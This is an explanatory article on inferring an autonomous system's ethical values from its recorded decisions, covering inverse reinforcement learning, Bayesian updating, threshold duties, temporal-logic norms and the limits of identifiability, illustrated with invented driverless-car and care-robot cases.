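# Inferring and refining an ethical model of an autonomous system from its decisions

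## What is inferred, from what, and for whom

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its actions without a person approving each one, such as a driverless car or a language model (a program that produces text) that can act through software tools. Some of these systems' decisions matter morally because someone gains or loses by them. Inferring an ethical model of a system means working backwards from those decisions to the values, weights or rules that would explain them.

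The observer starts from a record of cases, each listing a situation, the options available, and the option the system took. The ethical model is an explicit description that predicts the system's next choice. It may look nothing like the machinery that produced the decisions. For example, the explanations of an agent's behaviour in the examples of *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) make no reference to the agent's internal mechanisms. If a short list of penalties predicts what a self-driving car does when an ambulance comes up behind it, the observer has learned something useful, whether or not the car has a conscience.

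### Why anyone would want such a model

A system's builders can explain the ethics they designed into it, but the design is an imperfect guide to how the system behaves. Much of machine ethics had no need to infer ethics because its aim was to build them in. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, surveys the ways of doing this, from rule-based governors that veto forbidden actions to programs that learn from rewards. However, designers cannot foresee every situation their systems will meet. In one robot that Nallur describes, the programmers had coded Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as large negative scores, and a typo that still counted as valid code could have reversed the robot's priorities.

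A system that learns may have no written values to consult. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, point out that training gives a language model preferences and goals that nobody explicitly encoded, and they propose that auditors and regulators infer these from the model's outputs. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue that no one can exhaustively predict the behaviour of agents built on language models from their design, so researchers must observe, perturb and interpret it. That is a stronger claim than is needed here. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tracing the inner workings of a large network as difficult, and studying its behaviour as a complementary approach.

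Some people cannot inspect a system's internals, even if that would help. On July 8, 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles. Its public notice, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, quotes the letter's account of vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flashing lights, flares and smoke. A fire chief or resident who wants to predict what a vehicle will do must rely mostly on the record of its past behaviour.

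Before fitting an ethical model to a system's decisions, an observer has to establish what options the system had and what it had registered about them. An observer can seldom establish either from a single incident. CBS News, in *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self-driving cars in emergencies*, reported on a Waymo robotaxi that sat in the road while an ambulance tried to reach a shooting. In the video, the car inches forward and does not clear the way. Waymo told CBS that the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. The car may have given too little weight to the ambulance, or it may have given it plenty of weight and manoeuvred badly. If a car never detects the siren, its conduct is not evidence of how it weighs ambulances.

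### Whose values the data describe

A much larger literature uses nearly the same mathematics for a different purpose, to teach machines people's values. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to learn from human demonstrations what each value means in a given setting and how much weight each person gives it, so that software can act accordingly. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, fitted weights to the choices of people driving a virtual-reality car, who had to steer into one of two lanes with human figures in the way. The model reached 82% predictive accuracy. The same equations could be fitted to the choices of a driverless car, and the result would then describe the car instead of people.

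The same project can test an autonomous system and learn people's preferences. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) adaptively chooses test cases for systems such as drones, but the preferences it learns belong to the stakeholders who judge those systems. When a paper reports "learned values", it is worth checking who made the choices in the data.

### An ambulance and three unknown penalties

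An invented case shows the inference in its simplest form. Its setting is adapted from *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making* (Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues, 2023). A vehicle is blocking an ambulance, and giving way would cause some damage. The vehicle assigns a penalty *a* to blocking the ambulance, *c* to damaging one car and *h* to hitting a person. Penalties add up, so three damaged cars carry a penalty of 3*c*, and the vehicle chooses the option with the smaller total. The observer knows everything here except the values of *a*, *c* and *h*.

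The vehicle damages one car to let an ambulance pass. Blocking the ambulance must have been worse than damaging the car, so *a* is greater than *c*. In a second case, it blocks the ambulance when giving way would damage three cars, so *a* is less than 3*c*. In a third, it blocks the ambulance when giving way would mean hitting a pedestrian, so *h* is greater than *a*.

Only the ratios matter, because doubling all three penalties would not change any decision. The observer can therefore infer that *a*/*c* lies between 1 and 3 and that *h*/*c* is larger than *a*/*c*. The decisions set no upper limit on *h*/*c*, so a person might count for four cars or four million. To find a limit, the observer would need a case in which the vehicle hit somebody to avoid something else. The observer should stage that case in a simulator.

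With one ambulance and whole cars, only a case with two cars would narrow *a*/*c* further. Under every remaining ratio, the vehicle would damage one car rather than block the ambulance, but would block the ambulance rather than damage three or more. If all ratios between 1 and 3 are equally likely beforehand, the two outcomes of the two-car case are equally likely, and either rules out half of the ratios. If the vehicle damages both cars, the ratio lies between 2 and 3, and narrowing it further requires more than one ambulance. Two ambulances against five cars, for example, would test whether *a*/*c* is above 2.5. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies the general version, in which each further experiment can shrink the set of explanations that fit. This method requires an observer who can arrange experiments, whereas a bystander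 has to wait for a useful case to occur.

Written as negative numbers, the penalties form a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a number, with higher numbers for preferred ones. Inferring them is then a simple case of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns high reward, whereas Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define IRL as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They use a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the situation for the next one and the system maximises its reward over the whole sequence. The ambulance example has only one step, and so does the model that Bou and colleagues use for language models, where the prompt is the situation and the reply is the action.

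Engineers often want IRL for apprenticeship, which means making a machine perform as well as an expert. A wrong reward function may be good enough for that purpose. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but that its behaviour will still score close to the expert's under that function. An auditor, however, wants the reward function itself, and two reward functions that agree on every case so far may disagree on the next one.

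### When a decision does not fit

If the vehicle then blocks an ambulance when only one car is at risk, the earlier reasoning implies that *a* is less than *c*. But the decisions already recorded imply that *a* is greater than *c*, so no set of penalties satisfies both. The observer can allow for noise, add a missing feature, or drop the assumption that penalties are additive.

Allowing for noise means predicting probabilities. The usual device is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing option *x* over option *y* is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

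$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x) - R(y))}}$$

The chance is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, about 0.73 when they differ by 1, and about 0.95 when they differ by 3. The size of the penalties now matters as well as their ratio, because the vehicle's choices go from erratic to very consistent as the penalties grow.

When choices are probabilistic, the observer can no longer rule out candidates and has to weigh them instead. The initial weights are the prior. Multiplying each weight by the probability that its candidate gave to the observed decisions, then rescaling the results to sum to one, gives the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced this Bayesian treatment to IRL, so the result is a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single reward function.

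In this example, *c* is fixed at 2 and *a* has three candidate values, equally likely at the start. If *h* is very large, the pedestrian case is close to certain under all three and drops out of the sum.

| Candidate *a* | Chance of damaging one car | Chance of blocking, three cars at risk | Chance of blocking, one car at risk | Posterior before the odd decision | Posterior after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
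| 1 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 16% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 42% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 42% | 8% |

The two one-car decisions went opposite ways, and as evidence between *a* = 1 and *a* = 3 they cancel exactly. The candidate *a* = 5 loses the most support, because it gave one of them a chance of only one in twenty. After four decisions, the observer does not know whether this vehicle ranks an ambulance above a car. Repeating the one-car case is now a better next test than the two-car case, because twenty repeats should damage about five cars if *a* = 1 and about fifteen if *a* = 3.

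The result also depends on how the prior was chosen. Giving the three candidate values equal probability is an assumption, and excluding every value above 5 is a bigger one. Sivill makes this complaint about an earlier model of human moral judgement, whose bell-shaped priors seemed to have been chosen mainly for practicality. The prior matters a good deal with four decisions but would usually matter little with four thousand, as long as the true value was not excluded from the start.

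The vehicle may have been consistent, though, if the two one-car cases differed. The first car might have been empty and the second might have had a family in it. If occupants have their own penalty *o*, the whole record fits again as long as *c* < *a* < *c* + *o*. The problem is that any two real scenes differ in some way, so an observer who may add a feature for every surprise can fit any past record.

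Giving up the additive form is the more drastic step, and it is not enough if the two cases are identical in everything the model takes as input, because no fixed rule, additive or otherwise, can then give two answers. The rule must also depend on something else, such as what happened earlier. For example, a vehicle that tolerates one damaged car per journey and refuses a second would produce exactly this record, which no fixed weight per damaged car can describe.

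All three repairs fit the four decisions. The observer can tell them apart by testing their predictions on decisions held out from fitting the model. If occupants are the explanation, the vehicle will damage empty cars and spare occupied ones. If it is the journey limit, the vehicle will damage the first car and spare the second, whoever is inside. If it is noise, neither the occupants nor the order of the cars will help predict the decisions.

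The evidence discussed so far consists of choices. Economists also infer what people value from their choices, and call the results revealed preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses their choice models together with IRL. Stated preferences are the values that someone endorses when asked. A car has no stated preferences, unless its developer's manual counts as stating them. A language model can answer questions about its values, so the observer has a second source of evidence and must decide what to do when it conflicts with the model's choices.

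### Three meanings of "iterative"

Papers in this area often describe their methods as iterative, and they do not all mean the same thing.

Refining can mean updating on new evidence. In the table, the posterior of 16, 42 and 42 per cent served as the prior for the odd decision. Bou and colleagues do this on a larger scale by splitting their data into rounds and using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The spread of the distribution should shrink with each round. If it grows, they treat that as a sign that the evidence conflicts or that the model has the wrong form, which is roughly the position of the ambulance observer after the fourth decision. Updating can also include choosing which evidence to collect. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes active learning, in which the learner uses the entropy of the posterior, a measure of uncertainty,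 to pick the situations to ask about next.

Refining a model can also mean correcting it by counterexample. Someone finds a case that the model gets wrong and changes the model until it gets that case right, as the ambulance observer did by adding occupants. This doesn't require probabilities. Akintunde and colleagues propose a loop of this kind, but the model it corrects is the stakeholders' idea of acceptable driving, not a model of the vehicle.

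The repetition may also be entirely inside the fitting algorithm. Abbeel and Ng show that their algorithm stops after a small number of iterations, where each iteration is a round of computation. The algorithm tries a reward function, computes the behaviour it would produce, compares that behaviour with the demonstrations and then tries another reward function. The demonstrations stay the same throughout, so a method can be iterative in this sense without using any new decisions.

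## Forms an ethical model can take

An observer picks the form of an ethical model before fitting it, and the form limits which ethics the model can express. For example, the ambulance observer wrote the vehicle's ethics as three penalties, which cannot express a limit of one damaged car per journey. The form also limits who can use the model, since a formula that only its author can follow is of little help to a fire chief.

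### Weighted values

Penalties are a special case of weights, which can apply to any feature of an outcome, good or bad. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) fits weights to people's answers rather than to a car's decisions. The answers come from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whether a driverless car should stay on course or swerve when either choice leads to deaths.

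The model describes an outcome by counting who survives it. A table then converts characters into more abstract features, so that a female doctor counts once under "female" and once under "doctor". The utility of the outcome is the weighted sum of its features:

$$u(\Theta) = w^{\top} A\,\Theta$$

Here Θ is the list of counts, *A* is the conversion table and *w* is the list of one person's weights. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference in utility between swerving and staying into a probability of swerving. For example, a hypothetical respondent might give 0.5 to any person and a further 1 to a doctor. A doctor with one companion is then worth 2 and three strangers are worth 1.5, so this respondent would save the doctor's pair about 62% of the time.

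A typical visitor answers 13 dilemmas, which is too few to pin down 18 weights. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that each person's weights vary around the average of a group, such as a country:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

The observer uses a hierarchical Bayesian model to infer the group average $w^g$ and the individual weights together. The matrix $\Sigma^g$ records how much members differ and which weights tend to go together. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, the observer can learn about both weights from one answer about an infant.

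To test the hierarchical model, Kim and colleagues fitted it to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They repeated this with samples of between 4 and 128 people. The model's predictions improved as the sample grew. A version that fitted each person separately did not improve, because it did not use one person's answers to predict another's. Versions that gave everyone the same weights did improve, but they did not capture the differences between individuals.

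The same structure could describe machines, with successive versions of a driving program as the members of the group. An observer could then make a rough estimate of a new version's priorities after a handful of decisions. But the model pulls every estimate towards the group average, so the estimates could be slow to reflect an update that changed the vehicle's priorities.

A list of weights shows at a glance which features count for more, but predicting the decision in a close case still takes arithmetic. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) repeats a criticism that human instructors can find reward functions hard to understand and correct. Weights on broad values such as safety are harder still, because they also need a grounding function, a rule for determining how far each outcome satisfies the value.

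### Duties with thresholds

Weights cannot describe a system whose priorities change as the stakes rise. For example, a care robot might respect a patient's refusal when one unit of autonomy stands against one unit of harm, but override the refusal when two units stand against two. A robot that followed weights would respect both refusals if autonomy had the larger weight and override both if harm did.

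Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, say they had already proved that linear weights cannot capture such relations between duties, and they built a program that learns thresholds instead. The program is based on W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which binds unless another duty overrides it (Anderson and Anderson, 2015, *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*). Defenders of that idea had relied on intuition to say which duty takes priority in a given case, whereas GenEth infers a general rule from the cases.

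The program represents each action as a list of whole numbers, one for each duty. A number is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. A case is the preferred action's numbers minus the other action's. A principle is a list of clauses, each of which sets a minimum for one or more of these differences. One action counts as preferable to another if the differences between them meet at least one clause.

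GenEth learns by inductive logic programming, a technique that finds logical rules to fit examples marked true or false. It starts with a principle under which every action is preferable to every other. It then raises the principle's minimum requirements until the principle accepts no false examples. If this also excludes a true example, GenEth adds a clause to cover it.

Two of Anderson and Anderson's cases illustrate the steps. Both concern whether a car should take control from its driver, and the duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy, in that order.

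In case 1, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). Ethicists prefer leaving the driver alone, so the case is recorded as the second set of scores minus the first, (0, 0, 2), and the model must reject the reverse, (0, 0, −2). Differences can run from −2 to 2, so all the minimums start at −2. Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 is enough to exclude the reverse.

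In case 2, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1), leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1), and the ethicists want the car to take control. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives (0, 2, −2). The principle from case 1 rejects taking control, because −2 is below its autonomy minimum, and accepts leaving the driver alone. GenEth corrects this by adding a lane minimum of −1 to the existing clause, which rules out leaving the driver alone, and adding a second clause that allows taking control.

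| Candidate answer | Difference | Lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 | Lane ≥ 1 | Preferable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: leave the driver alone | (0, 0, 2) | met | not met | yes |
| Case 1: take control | (0, 0, −2) | not met | not met | no |
| Case 2: take control | (0, 2, −2) | not met | met | yes |
| Case 2: leave the driver alone | (0, −2, 2) | not met | not met | no |

Anderson and Anderson's full example has six cases, adds duties to keep to the speed limit and to prevent harm to people, and produces five clauses. Weights of 2 for staying in lane and for preventing harm, and 1 for each of the other three duties, also give the ethicists' answer in all six cases, so the example does not need thresholds.

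The two models disagree about cases outside the six. Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to miss a pedestrian, and the car could take control and steer back. Steering back is better for staying in lane, which is enough to satisfy one clause, while leaving the driver alone is better for preventing harm, which is enough to satisfy another. Each action is therefore preferable to the other, which GenEth treats as a tie. The weights clearly favor leaving the driver alone.

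Anderson and Anderson warn that a principle drawn from so few cases is incomplete, and GenEth would refine it if given a case like this one. But a lay reader could not detect the tie from their informal summary of the principle, which is that lanes are important and that collisions and harm to people should be avoided.

An evaluation of GenEth compared its answers with those of five ethicists, but no lay readers, on 28 questions from four domains. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. About 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had trained on, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that ethicist, agreement was 95 of 112, or 85%.

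Ethicists provided all of GenEth's labels. If a vehicle's own decisions replaced those labels, the algorithm would run unchanged, but "preferable" would only mean "chosen by this vehicle". For example, if a car took control from the driver in case 1, GenEth would infer a duty to minimise respect for the driver's autonomy. That duty might predict the car's decisions well, even though no ethicist would accept it.

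Contradictions would also need different treatment. When two identical cases have opposite verdicts, GenEth treats both verdicts as correct and prompts the user for a missing feature or a finer scale. That is reasonable when the verdicts come from ethicists who have reached a consensus, but a vehicle may be erratic. The program would then keep adding distinctions to explain noise, much as the ambulance observer could always add another fact about the occupants. The observer would also have to supply the scores that the ethicists supplied, without knowing whether the vehicle registers the same features.

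Machine labels do have one advantage, which is that they can cover cases on which ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson want machines to stay out of such decisions, and GenEth has no agreed verdicts to learn from in them. A vehicle on the road still has to act in these cases, so its record will include them.

### Rules with exceptions

Inductive logic programming can also produce ordinary if-then rules. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that checks answers given by people or programs in customer-service chats against a company's code of ethics. Such codes are usually too abstract to apply directly. When the monitor has no rule that settles a case, a human expert labels the answer as ethical or unethical, and the learning module infers a rule from the label.

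In their example, a customer asks about a product's features and the chatbot replies that the product is environmentally friendly. The learned rule is short:

`unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).`

In words, an answer is unethical if it is a sensitive slogan and nothing shows the slogan to be relevant. The "not" makes irrelevance the default. The monitor has no information about relevance, so it labels the answer unethical, and it removes the label if someone adds the fact that the slogan was relevant. A default with exceptions is close to how people state many moral rules, and it is awkward to write as a sum of weights.

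The rule is readable, but it depends on someone having listed "environmentally friendly" as a sensitive slogan. The monitor can translate only simple sentences into logic, and Dyoub and colleagues tested it on a very small set of examples.

Their rule describes what the company should accept, but it would not predict what the chatbot will say. To predict that, the observer would label each possible answer by whether the chatbot gave it. The resulting rule might be that the chatbot uses an environmental slogan whenever one is available, whatever the customer asked. Comparing this rule with the company's would show where they differ.

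### Norms that depend on history

The vehicle with a limit of one damaged car per journey needs a model with memory. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) claims that IRL alone cannot represent some agents that follow norms. Standard IRL looks for a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The best behaviour under such a reward depends only on the current state, so the reward cannot account for cases where the same state calls for different actions because of what happened earlier.

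Their example is a care robot whose patient occasionally gives or withdraws consent. The robot should give care exactly when the patient's latest signal was consent, but the patient gives no signal at most steps. In simulation, a robot that followed this norm provided 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, and an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred a reward from them. The resulting behaviour was wrong on between 30% and 70% of steps in each of 500 trials.

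The simulation supports the claim less well than those figures suggest. The robot's state included whether it had given care at the previous step. A robot that has obeyed so far can therefore keep obeying by following any signal it receives and otherwise repeating its last action. That policy needs only the current state, and a reward of 1 for following it and 0 for departing from it would make it optimal. But Kasenberg and colleagues gave the IRL algorithm one feature per state, so the reward seems not to have depended on actions. Because the signals arrived at random whatever the robot did, a reward that depends only on states favours the same action everywhere. A robot that always gives care, or never does, will be wrong about half of the time.

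Without a record of the robot's last action, a moment without a signal looks the same after consent as after a refusal, and no reward defined on the remaining information can distinguish the two. Even with the record, a robot that repeats its last action and a robot that tracks consent behave differently after a mistake. If each wrongly withholds care once, the first will keep withholding it until the next signal, while the second will resume care at the next step. An observer who sees a mistake should therefore check what the robot does next.

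The alternative that Kasenberg and colleagues propose is to infer a norm in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic. *G* means "now and always", *X* means "at the next step" and *U* means "until". The consent norm becomes:

$$G\big((\text{given} \to (X\,\text{care}\;U\;\text{withdrawn})) \wedge (\text{withdrawn} \to (\neg X\,\text{care}\;U\;\text{given}))\big)$$

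Their algorithm searches over formulas and scores each one on its length and on how much better the observed behaviour satisfies it than random behaviour would. It measures a violation by roughly the smallest number of time steps that must be deleted for the rest of the record to comply. The comparison with random behaviour is needed because every record satisfies a formula such as "the robot either gives care or does not", which explains nothing. For each candidate, the algorithm also builds a small state machine that tracks as much history as the formula requires.

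Kasenberg and colleagues accept that IRL could handle this example if the designers added the patient's current wishes to the state. But they argue that nobody can know in advance which parts of the past will matter to a norm that hasn't been learned yet, and that knowing this is nearly the same as knowing the norm. Putting the whole history into the state doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would never meet the same state twice. They allow that another method could learn the reward and the necessary memory together.

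This answer is stronger for a robot that must pick up unfamiliar norms than for an auditor who already suspects that consent matters and can add it by hand. Norm inference also needs advance knowledge, since someone has to supply the vocabulary, including the proposition that consent has been given. It is also slow. Kasenberg and colleagues do not report recovering the consent norm from the demonstrations, and say only that their search could find it in principle but would take a long time. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a proposal that combines explicit norms with IRL.

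An inferred norm can also match the behavior of a system that has no norms. In a second experiment, Kasenberg and colleagues gave agents random rewards for reaching the cells of a four-by-four grid and inferred norms from their movements. In many of the 50 trials, an apprentice that followed an inferred norm earned nearly as much reward as the original agent. A formula that predicts a robot's conduct is therefore useful to an auditor but is poor evidence that the robot contains a rule.

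### Norms that depend on the alternatives

Whether an agent prefers one option to another can depend on what else is available as much as on the past. Suppose an agent takes the medium slice of cake when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. No fixed ranking of slices fits both choices, because the first puts medium above small and the second puts small above medium. The rule "never take the largest, and otherwise take the biggest you can" fits both.

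The rule comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

Tests that offer only two options at a time would not reveal the rule. This agent takes small over medium, small over large and medium over large when choosing from pairs. A Bradley-Terry model would fit those choices perfectly by ranking small slices highest, and would then wrongly predict that the agent takes the small slice from the full plate. More data from pairs would only make the observer more confident in that prediction.

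In *Norm-Constrained Choices*, Xu (2007) models an agent's choices in two stages. A norm first removes the unacceptable options, and the agent then picks the best of the rest according to a fixed ranking. Xu also proves which patterns of choice reveal a norm of this kind. In one such pattern, an option that is chosen over each of two others separately must not be chosen when all three are available, whereas an agent following only a ranking would still choose it.

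Small differences in the norm have consequences that an observer can test. Xu's agent leaves a lone slice on the plate because it is the largest one there. The agent in Baigent and Gaertner's *Never Choose the Uniquely Largest* (1996) avoids the largest slice only when no other slice is as large, so it will take one of two equally large slices. Xu notes that their norm also permits taking a lone slice.

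Norms can take many other forms. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) represent any norm as a list of forbidden choices, each naming a set of options and the item that the agent may not take from it. Once the norm is known, they can test whether a ranking explains the remaining choices. An auditor also has to infer the norm, and an unrestricted list is too flexible for that because it could explain any record by forbidding everything the system passed over. A short rule such as "never take the largest" is worth testing because the record could contradict it.

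A reversal of this sort can come from new information rather than a norm. Bossert and Suzumura discuss another of Sen's examples, in which someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home when the acquaintance offers cocaine as well, because the guest has learned something about the host from the extra option. A system under study might likewise change its choice because a new option changed its estimate of the situation. Norms also don't always produce reversals. *Choice, norms and revealed preference* concludes that choices shaped by a norm may or may not be consistent with a single ranking.

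Some philosophers think the puzzle comes from describing the options badly. Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, argues that a description should include every feature that matters to the decision, and that Sen's inconsistencies then disappear. "The medium slice when a larger one is there" and "the medium slice when it is the largest" become different options, and weights can account for the choices. Suppose the slices are worth 1, 2 and 3, and being the largest subtracts 3. With all three on the plate, the small, medium and large slices score 1, 2 and 0, so the agent takes the medium one. With only the small and medium slices, the scores are 1 and −1, so it takes the small one.

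This works, but the ranking now rules out far fewer choices. Each time the observer splits an option in two, the record holds fewer comparisons between any given pair of options, and if a slice counts as a different option on every plate, no choice can contradict another. Neumann accepts that this is a "less aggressive" notion of consistency. The observer also has to know that being the largest is the feature to add, the same difficulty that Kasenberg and colleagues raised about history. A richer description is a good fix when the observer can name the feature in advance and check it on held-out decisions.

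### The forms compared

An ethical model can also be an exemplar, such as a "robotic saint" whose conduct is the standard of comparison. It can be a program that computes a reward for each outcome, or a list of principles in ordinary language, such as those the Inverse Constitutional AI method extracts from recorded choices. The entries on readability below are judgements, because there is little evidence from readers. Anderson and Anderson tried GenEth only on ethicists, and Kasenberg and colleagues argue that norms are easier to interpret but did not test this on readers.

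| Form | What it can express | How an observer gets it from cases | Can a lay stakeholder read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted values | Trade-offs that add up | Fit weights to choices | Yes for the order of importance; close cases need arithmetic |
| Duties with thresholds | Priorities that change with the stakes | Raise minimums and add clauses | In translation, which can hide gaps |
| If-then rules | Defaults, exceptions and bans that depend on the other options | Inductive logic programming | Mostly, if the terms are familiar |
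| Temporal-logic norms | Duties that depend on history | Search over formulas | Only in translation |
| Exemplars | Conduct that nobody has put into rules | Find or describe an agent that would choose the same way | Yes, but readers may disagree about new cases |
| Program code | Almost any definite rule, including memory | Write candidate programs and revise them | Only with programming knowledge |
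| Plain-language principles | Broad values, often vaguely | Summarise recorded choices | Yes, but two readers may predict different decisions |

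## What decisions alone cannot settle

Whatever form an observer chooses, more than one ethical model of that form will usually explain the recorded decisions equally well, a condition called non-identifiability. In the ambulance example, every ratio between 1 and 3 was still possible after three decisions. More decisions would narrow that range, but some other ambiguities will remain no matter how many decisions the observer sees.

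### Different rewards, same behaviour

Ng and Russell begin *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* by characterising every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state the system can be in. If *R* lists the reward for arriving in each state, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action *a* and in every state,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0$$

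Here $P_\pi$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy, and $P_a$ gives them when the system takes action *a* instead. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the total discounted reward the system can expect from each state if it follows the policy. The condition therefore requires the policy's next action to be at least as good as any other.

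If every state has the same reward, the left-hand side is zero and every policy satisfies the condition. A vehicle whose penalties *a*, *c* and *h* were all zero could have made any of the decisions in the ambulance example. The observer ruled this out only by assuming that the vehicle was not breaking ties.

Rescaling the rewards, as with the ambulance penalties, doesn't change the decisions either. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Amin and Singh, treats this ambiguity as superficial. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 express the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the paper rescales every reward function to run from 0 to 1. Constant rewards are harder to deal with, because a system that is indifferent between outcomes may happen to behave as if it had values. A method guaranteed to detect indifference would then misjudge a system that really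 had those values. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to recover the reward only when it is not constant.

Behaviour in one environment can fit two different sets of priorities. In the paper's example, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to square *x*. Only *x* may be rewarding, or square *y*, which lies on the way, may carry a smaller reward. Moving the walls distinguishes the two explanations. If the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, then *y* must carry some reward, and the observer also learns roughly how much.

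### Which gaps matter

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows how ambiguous the reward function remains when an observer has unlimited data from one environment, and which later uses can tolerate that ambiguity. The ambiguity is harmless if every remaining reward function leads to the same answer to the observer's question.

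One harmless gap comes from potential shaping, which gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* by

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

These changes cancel over a whole journey, except for the one for the starting state, which no decision can alter. For example, ignoring discounting, a reward function might add 5 when a vehicle pulls up beside a cyclist and subtract 5 when it moves off. The vehicle would drive the same way if both entries were removed, but an auditor who read only the first would conclude that the vehicle was rewarded for being close to cyclists. Comparing the totals for whole courses of action is safer than reading single entries.

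The second, more troubling gap is that the rewards for an action's possible outcomes can change without affecting behaviour, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. In an invented case, a vehicle can wait behind a parked van, for a reward of 0, or edge past it, with a 10% chance of hitting someone who steps out.

| Reward for passing safely | Reward for hitting someone | Expected reward at 10% risk | Expected reward at 50% risk |
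|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −10 | −50 |
| −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| −11.1 | 0 | −10 | −5.6 |

The model in the first row penalises hitting someone, the second penalises edging past the van whatever the outcome, and the third treats a collision as the better outcome. All three predict the same behaviour when the risk of a collision is 10%. If fog raises that risk to 50%, the first model predicts that the vehicle becomes much less likely to edge past, and the third predicts that it becomes more likely to.

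Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an observer infers a reward in one setting and uses it in another, the expected reward of any action whose consequences differ between the two could be anything. Their proof requires rewards that depend on an action's consequences, which an ethical model would almost certainly need. The example also suggests a remedy. If the vehicle's expected rewards can be inferred from how often it makes each choice, observing it at both levels of risk is enough to determine both numbers.

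How the system chooses also affects what an observer can learn. If it always takes the action it ranks highest, the observer can learn which action that is in each state, but not how the system ranks the others. For example, watching a car that always brakes for pedestrians doesn't show what it would do if its brakes failed.

A noisy system can reveal more. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its value, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula when there are two options. How often the system chooses each action then shows how much more it values one than another, and the only remaining ambiguities are potential shaping and the averaging in the table. Comparisons between short pieces of behaviour can reveal even more. With unlimited comparisons from a judge who has this kind of noise, we can determine the reward of every possible step,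 whereas a judge who never errs gives us only an ordering.

Skalse and colleagues consider human judges. A language model could judge its own behaviour, but its answers would be stated preferences and might not come from the same reward as its actions. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources of data helps when each leaves different aspects of the reward undetermined. But within one environment, most sources seem to leave similar aspects undetermined, which is another reason to use several environments.

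### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh show how much an observer could learn by controlling where every action leads. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the system choose, within each pair, between staying and moving to the other state. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst.

The remaining states need a gamble. In each one, the system can stay for certain, or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If it gambles, the observer raises α in the next experiment, and if it stays, the observer lowers α. The search closes in on the probability α* at which the two are equally good:

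$$R(s) = \alpha^{*} R_{\min} + (1 - \alpha^{*}) R_{\max}$$

A state where the system switches at 0.3 is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment tests all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 21 experiments would be enough.

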